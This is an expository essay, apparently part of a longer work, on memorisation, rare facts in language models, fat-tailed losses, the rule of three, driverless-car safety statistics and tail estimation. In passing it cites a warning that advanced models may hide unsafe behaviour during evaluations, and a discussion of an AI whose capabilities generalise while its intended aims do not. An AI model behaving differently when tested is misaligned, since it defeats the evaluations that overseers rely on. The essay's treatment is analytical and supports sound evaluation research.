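In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by suppressing memorisation. They gave every training image an extra, random label and added an output to the network that was trained to predict that label. The output can predict it only if the network retains information specific to each image, so they penalised the network whenever the prediction was correct.

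The penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, on the full ImageNet collection of about 1.3 million photographs. On a version with many small classes, it left the network unable to recognise the classes with few training images. This fits Feldman's account, in which memorising helps where examples are scarce. The test is imperfect because penalising the last layer moved some of the memorisation into earlier layers. It is also unclear how far the theory's assumptions apply to typical datasets, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025).

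A memorised example can also be useful outside its own subpopulation. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to add the values shown in three images of digits, and included some kinds of handwritten character that each appeared only once. Networks that processed the three images separately could handle new sums containing two of these characters if they had memorised the training data. Networks that didn't memorise, or that took all three images as one input, did much worse.

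### Rare facts in language models

Singletons also limit what language models can get right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model, one trained only to predict text, to give false answers to at least 20% of questions about birthdays. The bound is less informative about finished products, since later training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage such admissions by giving them no credit.

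Leading models now store most of the rare facts researchers have tested, but have trouble recalling them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that preceded it in the source. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. When asked questions without the passage, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Letting it reason first raised these figures by 11.3 and 20.1 percentage points, respectively. Even less visited Wikipedia pages cover fairly prominent subjects, so the gap may be wider for more obscure facts.

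Models also differ in how rarity affects them. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the known facts about obscure entities and 47% of those about popular ones, but its statements about obscure entities were more often correct (69% against 62%). Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% of the known facts at every level of popularity. The three strongest models in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) gave no verified answer to fewer than 3% of its long-tail questions, but they left out some valid answers much more often.

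Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue that current evaluations hide how models perform on rare knowledge, and that this makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for rare but consequential failures. A benchmark of obscure facts would help show how models perform on rare knowledge, but it would do little for accountability if it counted a wrong birthday for a minor poet and a wrong dose for a rare disease as one error each.

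### What per-class accuracy leaves out

Under class imbalance, where some classes have far more examples than others, overall accuracy can hide complete failure on the small classes. About 54% of the 3.7 million pictures in a collection from North American wildlife cameras show domestic cows. A program that always answered "cow" would have an overall accuracy of about 54%. Its per-class accuracy, the share of each class's images it labels correctly, would be 100% for cows and 0% for the other 47 kinds of animal.

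Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, trained a classifier on this collection after limiting each class to 100,000 images. It labelled 99.40% of the test images correctly and did almost as well on the less common classes. However, the cameras take pictures in bursts, so many test images closely resembled training images. On pictures from a different collection, accuracy fell to 52.55% overall and ranged by class from 88% for coyotes to 0% for wild turkeys and horses.

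Per-class accuracy shows where a classifier fails, but not how much the failures matter. Let p_c be the frequency of class c, a_c the accuracy on it and L_c the average cost of an error on it. The expected loss per image is the sum over all classes of

p_c × (1 − a_c) × L_c.

Overall accuracy sets every L_c to 1. Averaging the per-class accuracies gives each class the same weight regardless of p_c, which assumes that an error on an animal a thousand times rarer does a thousand times as much harm. That may suit a conservationist looking for endangered species, but it is a value judgment that isn't based on measured harm. Errors within a class can also differ in how much harm they do. The classifier mistook 28 of the 63 horses for cows and four for cougars, and a false report of a cougar could close a hiking trail.

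Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored the severity of language models' factual errors from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions. Wang fitted a law that seismologists use for earthquakes, in which each additional point of severity divides the number of events by a constant factor. The factor was about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 for Ministral-14B, so DeepSeek's errors became rarer much more slowly as severity increased. This factor is an imperfect guide to harm, since across all 21 models it was only weakly related to the share of errors that were severe.

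A scale that stops at 4 cannot reveal a fat tail, and whether harm has one depends largely on how much harm each point represents. If each point meant ten times as much harm as the one below it and the scale had no top, the fitted slopes would be tail exponents of about 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.12 for Ministral-14B. Mean harm would then be infinite for DeepSeek-V3.2 and finite for Ministral-14B. Wang's data cannot show how much harm each point represents, because the ratings describe how wrong an answer is and leave out what happens to someone who relies on it.

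The medical benchmark *First, do NOHARM* assigns weights of 1, 8 and 24 to mild, moderate and severe harm. It uses these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable. The weighted score is more informative than a plain count of errors, but no error can count more than 24 times as much as a mild one, however much harm it does.

### Wentworth's fire insurer

In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth argues that fixing problems as they come up cannot deal with a long tail. He imagines a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. Claims reach about $5 million once a year, about $25 million once a decade and, in general, N million dollars once every N^1.5 months. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent that kind of fire, and over a few decades it eliminates 95% of fires.

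Wentworth puts the expected monthly profit at minus infinity both before and after these improvements. He argues that the fires that matter are the enormous ones that haven't happened yet, and that the company has done nothing about them. It also no longer has the smaller fires that might have served as warnings.

Wentworth's figures imply a finite average loss, not an infinite one. If claims exceed N million dollars once every N^1.5 months, then S(x) = x^(−1.5) with x in millions, so α is 1.5. If the rule holds from $1 million upwards, the expected claims are 1.5/0.5 = $3 million a month. The insurer profits in about three months out of four but still loses an average of half a million dollars a month. Wentworth appears to have got an infinite mean by using x^(−1.5) as the probability density, which would make α 0.5. Claims would then exceed $25 million every five months instead of once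 a decade.

This correction matters because α determines whether the repairs work. When α is 1.5, claims above T million dollars contribute 3/√T million to the monthly mean. If the company prevents every claim up to $25 million, its expected claims fall from $3 million to $0.6 million a month, and it becomes comfortably profitable. When α is 1 or less, claims above any level have an infinite mean, and Wentworth's conclusion holds exactly.

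Several commenters objected that an insurer's payouts have an upper limit. One guessed that claims would total $10 billion if every insured building burned down, which by Wentworth's rule would happen about once in 83,000 years, and concluded that the company would be profitable. A limit does make the mean finite, but with α = 1.5, a $10 billion limit lowers expected claims only from $3 million to $2.98 million a month, still more than the revenue.

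A limit on losses also doesn't ensure that fixing the common problems removes most of the expected loss. In the earlier example with s = 2 and b = 1, if losses are capped at a million, eliminating the 100 most common kinds of situation would prevent 99.4% of incidents but only 34% of the expected loss. With b = 0.5 and no cap, the same repairs would prevent 92% of the expected loss.

Losses far below any theoretical limit can still destroy a company. Wentworth gives the example of Knight Capital, once the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. In August 2012, someone accidentally connected a component that generated random test orders to the real market. Fixing the problem took about 45 minutes, and by then the losses had ruined the firm. Tests of the trading software would not have caught the mistake, because it was partly in how staff had installed the software.

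Replying to the commenters, Wentworth accepted that events are usually limited in size, with threats to humanity's survival as the main exception. He wrote that long-tail problems mostly come from large numbers of unrelated rare events, each with bounded consequences. Unlike the argument about the insurer, this one concerns the number of situations. His example is a driverless car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a failure. He counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where problems could occur. There are only about 1.2 billion different sets of six, but that is still too many for engineers to work through one at a time.

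One commenter doubted that engineers would have to. The commenter argued that a huge number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that a car that is safe on 99% of trips is more likely to fail by, say, mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Better recognition of cyclists would prevent that mistake on many roads. The commenter also pointed out that big technology companies build extremely complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. Wentworth answered that their software is still full of bugs, which the companies can tolerate because the bugs rarely kill anyone.

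The commenter thought that an AI system able to cause an existential catastrophe would have to generalise well, and would therefore cope with rare situations. Both accepted that this argument might fail if the system's abilities carried over to new situations but the aims its developers intended did not.

The effect of a general repair depends on which failures it covers. If it halves the probability of every kind of failure, including kinds nobody has seen, it halves S(x) at every level and halves the expected loss, if that is finite, but leaves the tail exponent unchanged. If it covers only situations that resemble past failures, S(x) may hardly change at the highest levels. The number of incidents can fall in either case, so an evaluator can't use that number alone to distinguish them.

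## What averages and clean test records fail to show

The case against relying on a test average rests on three premises:

1. The harm a system does in use is the sum of its losses.
2. The losses are fat-tailed.
3. The system will handle far more cases in use than in testing.

If all three conditions hold, the average test loss usually understates the expected loss per case, and the deployment is large enough for the difference to result in real harm.

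Adding up losses is one way to measure harm, and it works for wrong invoices, where ten cost about ten times as much as one. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that it fails for ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover. Destroying a whole system is worse than destroying a tenth of it ten times. An evaluator can account for this by assigning ruin a larger loss value, which gives rare losses even more weight.

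The premises about fat tails and scale are empirical, so no theorem can settle them. A developer can check the scale by counting cases, but it is much harder to find out whether a particular system's losses are fat-tailed.

The conclusion follows mathematically from the premises only if two further conditions hold. First, the test cases must be drawn independently from the distribution the system will meet in use. Navaie warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, which would break this condition and make the test results look even better. Second, the tail exponent α must be small. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and every test average understates it. If α is between 1 and 2, most test averages are below the mean. If α is above 2, the variance is finite, and the average of a large test is about as likely to be too high as too low. For example, a Pareto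 loss with α = 3 is fat-tailed, yet the average of a thousand draws is usually within a few percent of the mean.

The premise about scale matters because a deployment no larger than the test would probably have none of the enormous losses either. The claim about expected loss doesn't depend on that premise.

### A Pareto loss with mean 1

Suppose that a system's errors cause Pareto losses with α = 1.1 and a mean of 1. At this α the mean is 11 times the smallest possible loss m, so m is 1/11. The probability that a loss exceeds 1,000 is

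S(1,000) = (1/11,000)^1.1 ≈ 1/28,000.

Losses above 1,000 average 11 × 1,000 = 11,000 and have a probability of 1 in 28,000. Multiplying the two gives 11,000/28,000, or about 0.39, so these rare errors account for about 39% of the expected loss.

The probability that a test of 1,000 losses contains none of these is (1 − 1/28,000)^1,000, or about 96%. Such a test will probably also contain too few losses in the hundreds. The table gives the approximate median test average for several test sizes. The true mean is 1 in every row.

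| Losses recorded | Chance of at least one above 1,000 | Median test average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.55 |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 0.87 |

If the system later makes a million errors in use, about 36 of them will each cause a loss above 1,000. The average loss per error will typically be 0.76, almost 40% more than in a typical test with 1,000 losses, even though the system has not changed.

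The sample average is unbiased here, which means that its mean over all possible tests equals the true average loss of 1. About one test in eleven gives an average that is too high, and some of these are far too high, since a single loss of 10,000 adds 10 to the average of a test with 1,000 losses. These few high averages offset the many low ones. A tester who runs only one test will most likely underestimate the average loss.

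### How slowly the average settles

The largest of n losses is typically about as large as the level that one loss in n exceeds. For a Pareto loss, solving S(x) = 1/n gives x = m n^(1/α). This one loss moves the average by x/n, which is

m n^(1/α)/n = m n^(−(1−1/α)).

When α is between 1 and 2, the typical error of the whole average shrinks at the same rate. ("Typical" here means something like the median error, because the standard deviation is infinite.) When the variance is finite, the combined effect of the ordinary losses shrinks more slowly, like n^(−1/2), so it determines how fast the error shrinks.

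| Tail | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to divide it by ten | Share of large tests that understate the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times | 50% |
| α = 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times | 67% |
| α = 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 1 million times | 83% |
| α = 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times | 91% |

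For α between 1 and 2, the share of tests whose average loss falls below the true mean approaches 1/α as the tests grow. More data makes the shortfall smaller but no less common. At α = 1.1, about ten in eleven large tests understate the mean, whether they contain a million losses or a billion.

Single losses also usually fall below the true mean. In a Pareto distribution that follows the 80/20 rule, the tail exponent α is about 1.16 and the mean is 7.25 times the minimum loss. A loss exceeds this mean with probability 7.25^(−1.16), or about 10%. Someone who judges a system by a handful of its mistakes will probably see only the smaller losses.

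Taleb writes that most standard statistics come from theorems designed for thin tails, and that people must adapt or abandon these methods when tails are fat. Abandoning the plain average makes sense at α = 1.1, where nobody could collect enough data to make it precise. At α = 1.5 that advice is too strong, because running a thousand times as many tests is expensive but can be feasible for software.

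### The rule of three

Many safety tests end without a single serious failure. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of n trials would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and call this the rule of three. A clean run of 100,000 trials gives a bound of 3 in 100,000, so the system could still fail 30,000 times in a billion cases without contradicting the test.

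If no failure can cost more than M, the expected loss per trial is at most M times the failure rate, so the clean run bounds it too:

expected loss per trial ≤ 3M/n.

With a million clean trials and a maximum loss of $1 million, the upper bound on the average loss is $3 per trial. With a maximum of $10 billion, it is $30,000. To keep the bound at a given level, the number of trials has to grow in proportion to the maximum loss. A clean run gives no bound unless there is a known limit on either the maximum loss or the average loss from a failure. The run can't provide that limit, because a test without failures contains no information about how bad failures are.

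The bound can be very loose. System B, the invented system from earlier, makes an error with a loss of 900,000 once in ten million inputs, which adds 0.09 to the expected loss per input. A tester who ran 100,000 inputs without seeing this error could claim only that it adds no more than 3 × 900,000/100,000 = 27, which is correct but 300 times the actual value.

Small failure rates are harder to accept when a single failure means ruin. Taleb and colleagues consider a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin, taken repeatedly. The chance of ruin reaches 63% after ten thousand rounds and approaches certainty as the rounds continue. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable. This conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the risk halved after every round, the total chance of ruin would never exceed two in ten thousand.

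A clean record misled people before the 2008 financial crisis. Financial data had been so stable since the 1980s that economists called the period the "great moderation". Meanwhile, financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another, and in 2008 their failures spread through the whole system. More years of calm data would not have helped much, because the system producing the data was changing.

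### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

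A test run with no deaths gives only an upper bound on the death rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. A few million miles without an injury would have been enough to set the equivalent upper bound.

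Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, applied the same reasoning to Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, he estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years without a death. The fleet has since grown much faster than that pace implied. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was covering more than 4 million miles a week in March, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

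Those miles did include a death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell onto the road and was killed by another car, according to the local news report *Data*. The Waymo car doesn't seem to have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes people who died through someone else's mistake, so a fair comparison has to count this death. With one death, the distance needed rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo acknowledges it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

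The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. The percentage for serious injuries corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. In three of its five areas there were none, which allows a direct use of the rule of three:

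| Area | Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

All three records are perfect, but they are not equally informative. In Los Angeles, the bound is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, the cars could be more dangerous than human drivers and still have had no serious crash. Human drivers would average only about two serious crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time.

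Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, independently checked Waymo's record. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

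Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for those years. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That bound is far above the human rate, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence that the cars kill fewer people. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to new places or other companies. Most other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

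In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (January 2026) argued that the question was open. The evidence on injuries now points clearly to Waymo driving more safely than humans in the areas where it currently operates, but the question remains open for deaths and for most other companies.

All these calculations treat the cars as one unchanging system. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini, who notes that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because separating them would leave too little data for each. Koopman calls it wildly favourable to assume that an update never introduces a new defect. A defective update could also reach every car at once. The resulting crashes would not be independent, and the relevant maximum loss would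 be the total harm the whole fleet could cause before someone stops it.

### When an average is good enough

Many losses are bounded or light-tailed, and averages work well for these. Injury crashes are a good example, because each crash counts once however bad it is and can injure only the people nearby. A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). After 271.3 million miles, the company's figure was 82%. The estimate hardly changed after a 38-fold increase in mileage, although the cities and methods also changed in between.

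Taleb and colleagues recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for risks whose harm stays local, and reserve the precautionary principle for harm that can spread widely and is irreversible.

A bound on losses helps only if it is low enough for the size of the test. Suppose the Pareto losses with α = 1.1 were capped, so that any loss above 1,000 counted as exactly 1,000. The true mean would then be 0.64, and a typical test average of 0.55 would be a tolerable estimate. With a cap of a million, the true mean would be 0.82, and the same test average would be a third too low.

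The answer can also depend on whose losses are counted. Teoh and colleagues mention two crashes that each shut down a driverless-car programme. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Each crash had one victim, so the direct harm was no greater than in many ordinary crashes, but the developers' losses were far larger. Average injuries per mile would have been a poor forecast of what those companies stood to lose.

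### Near misses

A test without disasters can still contain events that nearly became disasters. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In another, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. This crash adds nothing to a count of deaths, but an engineer can learn a lot from it about how the cars might kill someone.

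Near misses can also be used to estimate the number of severe events, if the ratio between minor and severe events is known. Human drivers on Waymo's streets would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, 58 of them serious, or one in 18. The Waymo cars had about 183 injury crashes, so the human ratio would predict ten serious ones, but there were only three. The estimate is of the right order of magnitude, and it is too high, which is the safer error. For a different system, the same method could give an estimate that is too low. Researchers who use near misses to forecast rare failures of language models must likewise assume that the pattern among milder events continues into the tail.

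### Tests that differ from ordinary use

Kalra and Paddock's distances apply to ordinary driving, where dangerous situations arise by chance. A tester can instead create them on purpose. Suppose a child runs into the road once in 100,000 miles, and a car handles 1,000 simulated cases without hitting anyone. By the rule of three, it hits the child in at most 0.3% of cases. Its rate of such collisions is then at most 0.003/100,000 per mile, or 3 per 100 million miles. Ordinary driving would take 100 million clean miles to give the same bound.

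Safety engineers in other industries cannot always rely on clean test records alone. Navaie notes that commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Showing this from a clean record alone would take three billion flight-hours, so manufacturers have to analyse and test an aircraft's parts before it carries passengers. Navaie presents the figure only as an analogy, because AI alignment has no comparable accident statistics or well-defined list of ways to fail.

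The main weakness of a test made up of chosen situations is its list of situations. The calculation about the child requires a realistic simulation and a good estimate of how often children run into the road, and it covers no other kind of accident. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars would avoid many of the human mistakes that cause fatal crashes, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that people rarely make, such as stopping in a freeway lane after a routing error.

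## Estimating a tail, and whether AI losses have a fat one

The tail exponent α largely determines how misleading a test average can be, so an evaluator who suspects a fat tail needs to estimate α. That estimate has to come from the largest recorded losses, which are usually few.

### Straight lines on log-log plots

If S(x) = cx^(−α), taking logarithms gives

ln S(x) = ln c − α ln x.

A power law is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, trace the habit of looking for such lines back to Pareto's work on wealth. They also show that a straight line is weak evidence of a power law. When they drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three samples looked roughly straight.

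On a log-log plot, the tail of a lognormal with a large σ bends very slowly. The one Corral fitted to historical epidemics has a slope of about −0.41 at a million deaths and −0.71 at 100 million. Only five of his 72 epidemics killed more than 10 million people, too few to see the bend.

Measuring the slope can introduce a further error. Clauset and colleagues simulated 10,000 draws from a power law with α = 1.5 (their paper gives the exponent of the density, α + 1). They then fitted a line to the logarithm of the histogram, a common method, and got an α of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.05, which was far smaller than the actual error. Fitting a line to the survival function came much closer, at about 1.48. However, even an accurate slope doesn't show that the tail is a power law.

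### The Hill estimator on eight losses

A better estimate of α uses the logarithms of the losses directly. If losses above a threshold u follow a Pareto distribution, then ln(X/u) is exponential with mean 1/α. The average of these logarithms estimates 1/α, so for k losses above the threshold

estimated α = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)].

This is the Hill estimator. Suppose that a system has caused eight losses above u = 10:

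| Loss | 11 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 27 | 40 | 70 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(loss/10) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.95 | 3.00 |

The logarithms add up to 8.84, so the estimate of α is 8/8.84, or about 0.90, which implies an infinite mean. Without the loss of 200, the estimate would be 7/5.85, or about 1.20, and the mean would be finite.

The standard error is roughly α/√k, which is 0.32 here, so eight losses are too few to tell whether the mean is finite. When α is close to 1, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 400 losses above the threshold. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 as a rule of thumb.

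The Hill estimator is still much less sensitive to a single loss than the average. If the largest loss were 2,000 instead of 200, the average of the eight losses would rise from 50 to 275, while the estimate of α would fall only from 0.90 to 0.72.

### Three laws for the largest loss

Extreme value theory studies the largest of n independent losses, M, as n grows. Once M is suitably shifted and rescaled, its distribution can approach only three kinds of limit. M is at most x exactly when all n losses are, so P(M ≤ x) = (1 − S(x))^n, which makes an example of each kind easy to work out.

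| Losses | Rescaled maximum | Probability that it is at most x, for large n | Limiting law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | n(M − 1) | e^x, for x ≤ 0 | Weibull |
| Exponential, mean 1 | M − ln n | e^(−e^(−x)) | Gumbel |
| Pareto, m = 1 | M/n^(1/α) | e^(−x^(−α)), for x > 0 | Fréchet |

In the Pareto case, the chance that one loss exceeds x n^(1/α) is x^(−α)/n. The chance that none of the n losses exceeds it is (1 − x^(−α)/n)^n, which approaches e^(−x^(−α)) as n grows.

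When the sample grows from a thousand losses to a million, the typical maximum rises from about 7 to 14 for exponential losses and from about 530 to 285,000 for Pareto losses with α = 1.1. For uniform losses, the maximum only moves closer to 1.

A single formula covers all three laws:

P(M ≤ x) ≈ exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. ξ is positive for the Fréchet law and negative for the Weibull law, and the Gumbel law is the limit as ξ approaches zero. This Weibull law has an upper end point, unlike the stretched Weibull distribution described earlier. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* gives the formula for events such as storms and floods.

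The Fréchet law applies exactly when the losses are fat-tailed, and then ξ = 1/α. Corral points out that heavy-tailed distributions that are not fat-tailed never lead to it. For example, the maximum of a lognormal sample follows the Gumbel law in the limit, as it does for a normal sample, though the sample may have to be enormous before the maximum behaves this way.

### Excesses over a threshold

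Keeping only the maximum of each period wastes data, since one bad year can contain several large losses. Analysts therefore often use every loss above a high threshold u. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which such a loss exceeds u approximately follows the generalised Pareto law:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

ξ is the same shape parameter as before, and β sets the scale. When ξ is zero, the law becomes the exponential e^(−y/β). When ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −β/ξ. An ordinary Pareto tail is the case ξ = 1/α and β = u/α. The mean excess is β/(1 − ξ) if ξ is less than 1, and infinite otherwise.

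If k of n recorded losses exceed u, the probability of a loss above any higher level x is approximately

S(x) ≈ (k/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

An analyst can use this formula to estimate the probability of losses larger than any on record, but the estimate is reliable only if those losses follow the same pattern as the ones just above the threshold. Researchers extrapolate the failures of language models in a similar way.

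The threshold u must be high enough to exclude ordinary losses, which give no information about the tail, but low enough to leave enough losses for the fit. One common method is to plot the estimate of α against the threshold and look for a stretch where it is stable, but two analysts can easily pick different stretches. Clauset and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises the largest gap between the fitted and observed distribution functions above it. In their simulations, this worked well when about a thousand observations lay in the power-law part. They consider it much safer to set the threshold slightly too high than too low.

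### Testing a power law against its rivals

A computer can fit a power law to any set of positive numbers, so Clauset and colleagues add two tests. They use the first to check whether a power law is plausible. They simulate a few thousand data sets from the fitted law, fit a new power law to each, and measure how far each data set is from its own fit. They reject the power law if no more than 10% of the simulated data sets are further from their fits than the real data are from theirs.

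Passing this test means little when the sample is small, because samples of 100 observations or fewer from the paper's lognormal and exponential distributions usually passed too.

The second test compares the power law with a specific rival, such as the lognormal. It calculates how probable the observed data are under each fitted distribution. R is the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities, so a positive R favours the power law and a negative R favours the rival. R can differ from zero by chance, so the test also estimates how much it would vary between samples. If R is small compared with that variation, the data can't show which distribution fits better. The choice still matters, because two distributions that fit the data equally well can imply very different frequencies for events more extreme than any observed.

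Clauset and colleagues applied these tests to 24 data sets that researchers had described as power laws, including deaths in wars, deaths in terrorist attacks and customers affected by blackouts. Some passed, some were marginal, and the tests ruled out a power law for several others. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), which found few power-law networks, used likelihood ratios in the same way. On his blog, Shalizi (2007) blamed many of the unsound power-law claims on theoretical physicists, who he said learn nothing about data analysis.

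Even if losses fail a test for a power law and a lognormal with a large σ fits them better, the average of a small sample can still be far below the true mean.

### Deaths have a maximum, and so do most losses

Most losses, including epidemic deaths and insurance payouts, have a maximum, so by the strict definitions their tails are light. Some people therefore object that no real loss can be fat-tailed.

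The objection is correct about the definitions, but in practice the distance between the maximum and the data is what matters. Cirillo and Taleb (2020) show in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* how to use extreme value theory while accounting for a maximum. Their data are the 72 epidemics that Corral later reanalysed. The average death toll is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths.

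They set the maximum H at 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020, and the minimum L at the lowest death toll they consider. They then replace each death toll Y with

Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

As the death toll Y approaches its maximum H, Z goes to infinity, so Z has no maximum and can follow a generalised Pareto law. The transformation hardly changes the figures for recorded epidemics. Corral calculates that it raises the Black Death's from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. Cirillo and Taleb fit the law to Z and then convert back to deaths, which guarantees that the mean number of deaths is finite.

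They used a threshold of 200,000 deaths, which 25 epidemics reached, and estimated ξ = 1.62 and β = 1.17 million. This corresponds to α = 0.62, so the mean would be infinite without a maximum. With the maximum, they estimated a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the sample. For all epidemics, they estimated a mean of 7 million, compared with 4.9 million in the sample. Both estimates are only about 1.4 times the sample mean, even though they call the tail extremely fat.

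Their fit seems to imply a much larger gap. They count the share of epidemics above the threshold twice, once in the scale parameter of their formula for the mean and again when they multiply by it to get the overall mean. Using β as the scale parameter instead gives a mean of about 57 million above the threshold and about 20 million overall, four times the sample average.

Both versions are imprecise because the standard error of ξ is 0.52. With β fixed, the mean above the threshold is about 14 million if ξ is one standard error lower, almost exactly the sample's, and about 147 million if ξ is one standard error higher.

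Cirillo and Taleb checked their result by randomly changing each death toll by up to 20%, and by randomly deleting one to seven epidemics. In 10,000 repetitions of each check, ξ stayed above 1. Corral replies that deleting events can't correct for events that were never in the list. The list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and it clearly omits many small early ones. But α hardly changed when he kept only the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, so the result doesn't depend on the Black Death.

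Corral's main criticism is about the shape of the tail. His *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) compared a power law with a lognormal using a likelihood-ratio test. The power law was adequate only for the 21 largest epidemics, and the lognormal fitted significantly better when he included smaller ones. The estimate of α also rises with the threshold, as it would for a lognormal. Corral estimated α at 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths. The Hill estimator, applied to the same list, gives about 0.44 above 350,000 deaths and 0.62 for the 18 epidemics that killed at least a million people. With so few epidemics, the last estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, so the rise is suggestive but not conclusive.

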